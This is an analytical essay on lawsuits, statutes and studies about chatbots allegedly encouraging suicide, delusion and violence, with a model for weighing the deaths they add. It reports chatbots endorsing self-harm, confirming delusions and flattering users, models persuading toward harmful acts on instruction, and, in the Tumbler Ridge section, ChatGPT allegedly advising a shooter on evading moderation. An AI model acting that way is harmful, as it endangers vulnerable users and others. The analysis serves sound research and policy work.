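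The trial never took place. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. Other plaintiffs can still use the ruling on duty, but it doesn't bind other courts and didn't decide anything about causation.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in its answer to the suit that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according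 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both facts would matter, but neither would settle the case. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that Adam would have died anyway. It also makes encouragement more dangerous, and it gave the system a reason to be careful if he had mentioned it. We can't tell from the number of referrals what the other messages said. Giving him a helpline number repeatedly would not have done him much good if the system had also agreed that his life was hopeless.

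A California court coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts, reinforced delusions and told people how to hurt themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight suits discussed in the motion for coordination concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the dead were adults, so arguments about children's immaturity will help only some of the families.

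Other suits make similar allegations about different victims:

- The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. That ruling was about which court should hear the dispute, not about what caused the deaths.
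- A woman says that ChatGPT pushed her stalker's delusion and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it had improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.
- A North Carolina couple say that Google's Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, "coached" her in a suicide plan. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case reached a federal court in California in November 2026.

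If the allegations are true, Soelberg's mother and the stalker's victim have the same complaint as the rich uncle whose niece poisoned him on a calm adviser's advice. They agreed to nothing, so a defence based on the user's free choice would be much weaker against them than against a user's family.

### Suits about information

The suits over the shooting at Florida State University show how hard it can be to separate encouragement from information. The widow claims that ChatGPT both encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed a federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting, as Sutton reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

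OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, in a motion reported in September 2026. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting. It also maintains that ChatGPT gave only factual answers. It would be much harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known his plan if he had described it than if each of his questions looked innocent on its own.

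In another suit, nobody seems to have intended harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

If the advice was wrong and she trusted it, she did not make an informed decision to risk her life. Even Glanville Williams's strict doctrine, which clears a person of responsibility for what follows from someone else's later free and informed choice, would then not protect the adviser. A chatbot that dispassionately gave a patient the wrong schedule would therefore have a weaker defence than one that encouraged an adult who fully understood the danger.

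### Suits about failing to warn

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. The attack injured 27 others, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated alerting the police but decided not to. She later opened a second account.

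Victims, their relatives and the Province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. In a motion that became public on 7 December 2026, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". People can regret failing to do something the law did not require, so his apology is not an admission of legal liability.

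OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in Canada. In dozens of motions filed in September, it said that courts in British Columbia are best placed to judge questions about local police, schools, gun laws and mental-health care, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). If the motions succeed, an American court may never decide whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty.

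The plaintiffs' accusation about the police concerns a failure to prevent harm, while their accusation of aiding and abetting concerns ChatGPT's own part in it. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. The second accusation could strengthen the first, because if ChatGPT helped to create the danger, OpenAI had a stronger reason than a bystander would to prevent the harm.

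This may be why OpenAI defends the conversations as well as denying a duty. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the shooter's requests and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help. OpenAI adds that she complained about newer versions of the chatbot and then used it over 90% less. If accurate, these figures make it less likely that ChatGPT steadily encouraged her. But so many refusals also make it harder for OpenAI to say that nothing about her was alarming.

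The public may soon be able to judge some of this from the conversations quoted in the complaints. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep those conversations sealed, apart from narrow redactions. She has not yet ruled on the complete logs.

Garcia also alleged a different kind of failure to warn, about the product itself. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway let that claim go ahead. A company can usually meet such a duty with a notice, much as a landowner can put up a sign. Reporting a user to the police, by contrast, requires a judgement about one person, and a mistake could harm someone innocent.

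### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and that "vulnerable people have been encouraged into suicide", but its legal claims are for deceptive and unfair trade practices and public nuisance. The attorney general says OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and that a memory feature, switched on by default, drew users into what felt like a personal relationship.

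On this theory, OpenAI persuaded people to trust ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was the hazard they met as a result. Public nuisance law has long covered passive hazards, such as an unfenced excavation beside a highway. The theory may also make the case easier to prove, because a state can generally ask a court to stop deceptive advertising without showing that a particular reply caused a particular death. It would still need that kind of evidence to hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths.

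### The defences

Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI says Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his suicide. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass protective measures or use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt lawsuit parental controls tos*.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument under its rule against bypassing safeguards when a user has hidden his purpose, because the system then had less chance to detect the danger. Its argument from the rule against suicide is much weaker. Terms of use are unlikely to deter a suicidal person, and a company that knows this can't treat the notice as a precaution. The court in *Hunt v. King County* rejected a similar excuse from a hospital.

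OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's highest court recognised that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did so. The court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient.

OpenAI can fairly say that the shooter was never its patient. A broad duty to report users would also send the police to the homes of many harmless people, since many people write violent fiction or describe angry fantasies. But these objections are strongest against a duty to search for dangerous users. OpenAI's staff had already looked at this account, thought it bad enough to ban, and discussed calling the police. A duty limited to cases like that would require little more than a sensible threshold for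 reporting and a phone call.

OpenAI answers that the Florida gunman could have found the same facts in public sources. This is an argument about factual cause, because if he would have found them anyway, ChatGPT's replies made no difference. The argument is fairly strong for a fact that takes one search to find. It is weaker if a chatbot collected scattered facts and fitted them to his plan, and weaker still for encouragement, because public sources can't respond to a person's particular doubts. The defence therefore depends on OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT did not encourage him.

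**Free speech.** Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what its characters say. In its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company pointed out that courts had often dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the real uncertainty is who is speaking.

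Goldman seems right that a chatbot's words are speech, but that would not decide the case. The radio station in *Weirum* was also speaking, and it still had to pay. A court would have to decide whether a private exchange with one vulnerable user deserves the same protection as a film or a song.

Conway instead treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, and not the "ideas or expressions" in it. This distinction helps plaintiffs who describe a persuader as a hazard. A family's case is more open to a free-speech defence the more it depends on what a character said rather than on a missing safeguard, which would make it resemble a suit over a missing fence. One might expect the opposite if the law gave encouragement extra weight.

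Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it says. He is right that the two overlap, since an age check would not have mattered if the conversations had been harmless. But the distinction is still useful, because a company can often add an age check or end a conversation without a court having to decide which opinions its chatbot may express.

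OpenAI also relies in *Raine* on section 230, the federal law that protects companies from liability for publishing other people's material. This looks like its weakest defence. The statute covers information "provided by another information content provider", and anyone who helps create material, even in part, counts as its provider. OpenAI seems to fit that description, because its chatbot composes its replies. OpenAI could answer that the chatbot composes them from other people's writing and in response to the user's prompts, but a newspaper columnist who learns from other people's writing and answers readers' letters is still the author of those answers.

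The section 230 defence is also hard to reconcile with a claim that the replies are the company's own protected speech. Character Technologies avoided that difficulty by relying on its users' right to listen. Even if section 230 did apply, plaintiffs could cite *Lemmon v. Snap*, where it did not protect Snap from a claim about the design of its Speed Filter.

### Statutes on encouragement and manipulation

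Legislatures have begun to deal with encouragement directly. Three laws take different approaches.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Is intent necessary? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
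| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Not intent to harm; the effect can be enough | 2 February 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users at risk to crisis services | No | 1 January 2026 |

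The Texas law refers to encouragement most explicitly, but it will seldom apply to the companies in these lawsuits because it requires intent. None of the main suits depends on proof that a company wanted its users to die. A company that trained a chatbot to be agreeable, and ignored signs that it agreed with suicidal people, might be reckless without intending to encourage suicide. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation first. A violation that the company cannot correct carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. But the law doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so the state could act against a system built to incite violence before any violence occurred.

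The European ban is closer to the philosophers' idea of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a technique noticeably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Honest argument should therefore be lawful, even when the advice is bad. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could protect a child, and perhaps an adult whose mental illness counts as a disability, but it doesn't mention loneliness or grief.

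According to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm. Article 5(1)(a) leaves some uncertainty because it refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a company might argue that nobody intended a habit its chatbot picked up in training. But under the same text a distorting effect can be enough, and the regulation would do little about chatbots if companies could escape it whenever they had not planned the wording.

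A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other serious breaches of the Act, the limits are €15 million and 3%. The higher limits apply to all the practices that the EU banned outright in Article 5, including social scoring and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, so they don't by themselves show that the EU gives extra weight to harm caused through persuasion.

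California's SB 243 treats the problem more like a passive hazard, such as an unfenced drop. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which may include general assistants as well as apps like Character.AI. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they might reasonably think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

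Unlike the Texas law, SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law applies whether or not the operator intended to encourage harm, and the protocol must address dangerous information as well as encouragement. This suits chatbots because their makers may not know in advance whether a given reply will inform or encourage.

None of these laws would clearly help the family of the younger man who asked a chatbot about the quarry. He wanted to survive the jump, so the chatbot did not encourage suicide, and the conversation might not have triggered a self-harm protocol. The Texas law would not apply because it requires intent, which was absent. The European ban might apply if the chatbot had deceived him or exploited a recognised vulnerability, but probably not if its assessment of the run-up had merely been too optimistic. His family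 would have to rely on negligence or product liability, as the walker's family would.

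## How much harm encouragement and passive hazards each add

To find out whether encouragement or passive hazards do more damage, we have to set blame aside and estimate the harm each adds, which is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without the persuader or the hazard. Blame is a separate question because a court can decide who is liable for one death without knowing how many others there have been.

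The harm that encouragement adds depends on how often it happens, how much it changes what people do, and how many deaths and injuries follow that would not have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 riders describe a quarry jump to a chatbot, which encourages 100 of them, and this raises the number of those 100 who jump from 20 to 30. If half of all jumps are fatal, 15 of the encouraged riders die, but 10 would have died anyway, so the encouragement added 5 deaths.

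Researchers have measured how often chatbots encourage harm and, for minor acts, how much persuasion changes behaviour. None of the chatbot studies below measured added deaths. Studies of passive hazards have come much closer to measuring them, because researchers can compare deaths before and after a barrier goes up.

### How often chatbots encourage harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked every one it marked as suicidal or violent.

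The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart, and discouraged violence in 16.7%, according to the chart. One sentence in the results gives 17% for encouragement, but this appears to be a slip, since it matches the figure for discouragement.

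These rates come from conversations that had already gone badly. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore can't apply the 9.9% to ordinary users.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots newer than GPT-4o on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. This kind of test shows how a chatbot replies at a dangerous moment, but doesn't measure how often users reach one.

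*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. In 0.076% of the conversations, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. Some of these users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, a much less serious harm than death.

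The true rates could be higher, because people who come to harm may never return to tell the chatbot. The study also provides little evidence about violence, because the researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, which would make about 1.2 million such people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT encouraged.

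OpenAI also tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its replies met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, and a reply can fall short of its standards without encouraging self-harm or suicide, so the 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received such encouragement.

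Even the 1.2 million is uncertain, because rare events are hard to count. If 150 in every 100,000 users are suicidal, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 149 people correctly and about 999 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

Chatbots may also endorse bad behaviour more mildly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. Among replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the action, but most replies seem not to have taken one. If each model answered every statement, roughly a tenth of all replies were endorsements.

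A chatbot might also encourage harm because somebody has told it to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested this by instructing models to persuade a simulated user of 100 plainly harmful propositions, such as that he should join in mass murder or human trafficking. GPT-4o tried for 59 of them, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. All these models now have successors, and the test measured obedience to a malicious instruction, which most users' chatbots never receive. Still, GPT-4o's developers had apparently guarded much better against it helping with a crime than against it urging someone to commit one.

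### How much encouragement changes what people do

Researchers can't ethically urge suicidal people to die, so they test persuasion on acts that matter much less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had just talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence.

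In separate experiments on political opinions, AI systems also beat champion debaters. Their advantage disappeared when they had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, so it probably came from the number of claims they could make. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. But the people in these experiments were talking to strangers, whereas the younger man at the quarry trusted the older rider. Trust may make a short remark more persuasive than a long list of facts.

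The AI systems' effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This is fairly reassuring about politics but less so about suicide, because an effect that lasts only an hour may be enough to lead someone in a crisis to attempt it.

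Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly chose some of them to receive a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, but a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance.

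The effect is small partly because 40% of the people with the persuasive version never saw it mention the subject. If we attribute the whole effect to the other 60%, it rises to about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because people seldom choose to have such conversations. This reasoning doesn't apply well to suicide, because a suicidal user may choose to raise the subject, perhaps every night. Also, nobody in the experiment received eight weeks of open persuasion.

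Flattery can also change how people judge their own behaviour. In the most realistic experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. The flattered group were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Two experiments with imagined conflicts found larger effects, which again suggests that simplified tests can exaggerate them. The researchers measured only what people said they would do.

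In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty by having participants roll a die in private and report the result. Participants knew that a higher number could earn them more money. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were evidently lying already. Those who had read AI-written advice to lie reported 4.59. The advice therefore added 0.61 points to the 0.48 points by which people exaggerated without it.

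Human-written advice worked about as well, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. The AI advice came from a small, old language model, so a current one might be more persuasive. But participants could gain at most a few pounds by lying, and only the researchers' funders lost money.

Giving away pennies, refusing to apologise and lying about a die are very different from killing oneself or someone else. Most people have very strong reasons not to kill, so we should expect the same amount of persuasion to sway far fewer of them. But people who talk to a chatbot about suicide may already be close to acting, and a little encouragement matters most to someone who is wavering. The experiments therefore make it plausible that encouragement adds some deaths, but we can't use them to calculate how many.

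### What barriers and bans achieve

The evidence about hazards is more direct. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of places where many people had died by suicide and the authorities then restricted access, usually with a barrier. The table compares the yearly number of suicides before and after. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the last column gives the range of plausible values.

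| Suicides counted | Ratio of after to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| All by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

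Suicides at the restricted sites fell by 91%, and there was no clear sign that people went elsewhere instead. The total number of suicides did not detectably fall, but any effect on it would have been too small for the studies to detect. Too and colleagues cite an Australian study in which places like these accounted for only 1% of all suicides. Even if barriers prevented 91% of those deaths and nobody died elsewhere instead, the national total would fall by just 0.9%.

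The 23% fall in suicides by the same method is better evidence that barriers save lives, but it is not conclusive because many of the studies did not adjust for existing trends or population changes.

Earlier research had found more displacement. Pirkis and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, estimated that suicides fell by 86% at the protected sites but rose by 44% at sites nearby, for a net reduction of 28%. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide* explains that one of the larger studies behind this estimate had found a brief 63% rise at nearby sites, which its researchers attributed to media reports. Over a longer period, suicides at those sites fell by 20%.

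A fence at the quarry might not work as well as a barrier on a bridge. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* estimates that barriers reduce suicides by 84% at bridges but only 28% at cliffs, and the cliff estimate is uncertain enough that the reduction could be due to chance. A long, irregular edge is presumably harder to close off. But displacement to other sites matters less for accidents, because a walker lost in fog isn't trying to find a drop.

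Restricting access to dangerous products can also prevent deaths. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), Steeg, Ledden and colleagues examined 20 reviews covering 179 studies. Bans on some highly hazardous products reduced suicide rates, while restrictions on other products had smaller or mixed effects. The researchers rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, and the reviews of barriers relied repeatedly on the same few sites.

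A ban can have very large effects. National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, reports that Sri Lanka had nearly 93,000 fewer suicides than predicted over a 20-year period after one such ban. Nobody can predict suicides that far ahead with much confidence, but even a fraction of that number would show how much harm a product can add without any encouragement.

Some deaths count as harm added by both encouragement and hazards. The persuaded rider at the quarry would have lived if the older rider had kept quiet, but he might also have lived if the landowner had fenced off the approach. If the fence would have saved him too, his death counts in full toward both totals. The two totals can therefore add up to more than the number of people who died.

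### Why counting cases does not measure added harm

ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide soon after using it, even if it has no effect on anyone. Too and colleagues cite an estimate of 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, or roughly 8.8 per 100,000 people in a population of about 8.2 billion. If 800 million ChatGPT users died by suicide at the same rate, about 70,000 would die each year, or 1,350 a week. The true figure could be higher or lower because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population.

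Suppose one in ten of these people told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts shortly before they died. Then 7,000 deaths a year would follow such a conversation, even if ChatGPT caused none of them.

Suppose investigators find that 140 suicides in one year followed an encouraging reply from the chatbot. These deaths are much stronger evidence against the chatbot than deaths that merely followed a conversation, but we still can't tell from the count how many of those people would otherwise have lived. That depends on how much the encouragement increased their risk. If it multiplied the risk by *r*, the number of added deaths is 140 × (1 − 1/*r*).

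| Encouragement multiplies the risk by | Deaths that would have happened anyway | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 140 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 112 | 28 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 35 | 105 |

All four rows would produce the same headlines and the same number of grieving families. The risk more than doubles only in the last row, and a family usually has to show an increase that large in court. The messages in a particular case may still justify a firmer conclusion about that death.

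A count of known cases can also be too low, because families may never see the conversations and some may prefer not to sue. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not help much, because distress may lead people to use chatbots.

### Harm that chatbots prevent

A count of deaths also leaves out people whom a chatbot helped to stay alive. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used the chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms afterwards than those on a waiting list. This is good evidence of a benefit, although the trial didn't show that the chatbot prevented deaths or worked as well as a human therapist. A general assistant might also do less good than a chatbot designed for therapy.

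Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. According to Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI systems reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A similar conversation might help someone who is starting to believe that his neighbours are plotting against him. It would probably do less for an established delusion, since psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence.

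The evidence about referrals to helplines is thinner. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but its published figures measure the quality of the replies rather than how many people called. Moore and colleagues found that many of their participants had repeated crises while using a chatbot, and suggest that a phone number may not be enough for everyone.

Even a modest benefit could outweigh the harm. Suppose that encouragement doubles the risk, so that 70 of the 140 deaths in the table would not have happened without it. If good replies prevented one in a hundred of the 7,000 deaths that would otherwise follow a conversation about suicide, they would save about 70 people. An investigator could identify the 140 people who died from their messages, but would struggle to identify anyone who lived because of the chatbot.

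### Studies that could measure the difference

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. A company could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encouraged them, but when it develops a safer version, it could give that version to randomly chosen users first and compare them with users still waiting for it.

The main difficulty is that suicide is rare. At a rate of 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the company would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Detecting a 1% reduction would take about 1.8 billion in each group, more people than use ChatGPT.

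A trial limited to users who had shown signs of suicidal intent could be much smaller. If their risk were 100 times the average, about 180,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a 10% reduction in suicides. The researchers would still need access to death records, with strong privacy protections. Or they could measure suicide attempts or contact with crisis services, which are more common than deaths but less conclusive.

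Researchers could also adapt the before-and-after method they use for barriers. If a company released a major safety update to its chatbot in different countries at different times, researchers could check whether suicides fell first in the countries that received it first. This would work only if the effect was large, because many other things influence a country's suicide rate and companies change their chatbots often.

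An easier approach would be to compare the conversations of users who died with those of survivors who had seemed equally distressed a few weeks before the deaths. If encouraging replies were much more common among those who died, that would suggest, but not prove, that encouragement adds harm. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the people most determined to die might receive the most encouragement.

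## Where an extra weight could enter a count of harms

Suppose researchers had run these studies and knew how many deaths a persuader and a passive hazard each add. We would still have to decide whether to compare the two totals directly or first adjust one because of how the deaths came about.

The totals come from a short formula:

added harm = people exposed × rise in probability of harm × severity

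Using the rise in probability leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. Each death has a severity of 1, and if we also count injuries, each injury has a severity between 0 and 1.

In a hypothetical example, an official can deal with only one of two problems. Every year, 100,000 people walk past unfenced drops, and 30,000 people describe dangerous plans to a chatbot that tends to encourage them.

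| | People exposed | Rise in each person's chance of dying | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfenced drops | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| Encouraging chatbot | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |

If both problems cost the same to solve, she saves more people by fencing the drops. Giving persuaded deaths an extra weight *w* changes her choice only if 3*w* is greater than 5, so *w* must exceed 5/3, or about 1.67.

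The weight she needs depends on the estimates. If the chatbot adds two deaths instead of three, the weight has to exceed 2.5. If it adds six, the chatbot comes first without any extra weight. Errors of this size would not be surprising, because nobody has measured how many deaths chatbots add. The official might learn more by paying for a better estimate than by debating whether the weight should be 1.5 or 2.

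Severity can also reverse the ranking. Some health economists count years of life lost instead of deaths. If the three chatbot users would each have lived another 60 years and the five walkers another 30, the chatbot costs 180 years and the drops cost 150. The official could then put the chatbot first while treating every lost year alike. (Counting years is controversial in its own right, because it favours the young over the old.)

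### Four places for a moral difference

Someone who thinks the three deaths caused by the chatbot involve a worse wrong could include that in the calculation as a multiplier, as a share of responsibility, or as a limit that no benefit can justify crossing. They could also leave it out. The table shows how each choice affects the example.

| Treatment of the moral difference | Drops | Chatbot | What happens |
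|---|---|---|---|
| No place in the count | 5 | 3 | The official fences the drops |
| Multiplier of 2 on persuaded deaths | 5 | 6 | The official fixes the chatbot |
| Landowners answer for 100% of each death, the chatbot company for 60% | 5 | 1.8 | The official fences the drops |
| Limit on what the company may do | 5 | 3 | The official fences the drops, and the company must fix its own chatbot |

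The multiplier expresses the outcome claim as a number. If the official applies it, five people die instead of three, and the official would have to tell the walkers' families that the extra deaths were worth accepting because a fall is a less objectionable way to die. A fixed multiplier also assumes that persuasion matters equally in every case, and Kagan criticised Rachels for that sort of assumption.

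Weighting harms by share of responsibility lowers the count for persuasion, because the person who made the decision usually bears some of the responsibility. This may suit a judge dividing damages, but it is a bad guide for the official, because preventing a death saves a whole life, however much the person saved contributed to the danger. If Blomberg is right that two people can both be fully to blame for one killing, the shares also need not add up to the number of deaths.

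A limit, by contrast, might forbid a company to keep offering a chatbot that it knows urges suicidal users to die, however many other people the chatbot helps. This restricts only the company and doesn't change the weight of either death toll. The doctrine of doing and allowing has the same structure. The official can therefore think that the company has a stricter duty than the landowners and still spend her own budget on fences.

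Leaving the moral difference out of the count doesn't require anyone to deny it, because courts can still consider it when they punish people.

### Counting persuasion's power twice

Some arguments for a multiplier rely on something the formula already includes. A common one is that persuasion deserves extra weight because it is so effective.

Suppose a plain list of facts about the users' plans would have raised their risk by 1 in 20,000, which adds 1.5 deaths among 30,000 people. The chatbot's encouragement raises the risk by twice as much, so it adds three deaths. That figure already includes the encouragement's greater power. If the official doubles it because encouragement is twice as powerful as a plain list of facts, she gets six, which is how many deaths the chatbot would add if its encouragement were twice as powerful as it is.

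The same mistake is possible with other features of persuasion. Vulnerable users are easier to sway, so the rise in probability is larger for them. A popular chatbot exposes more people. If a suicide leads other people to imitate it, their deaths also belong in the total. If an official has already included all of this, adding a weight because victims are vulnerable or because the chatbot is popular counts those facts twice.

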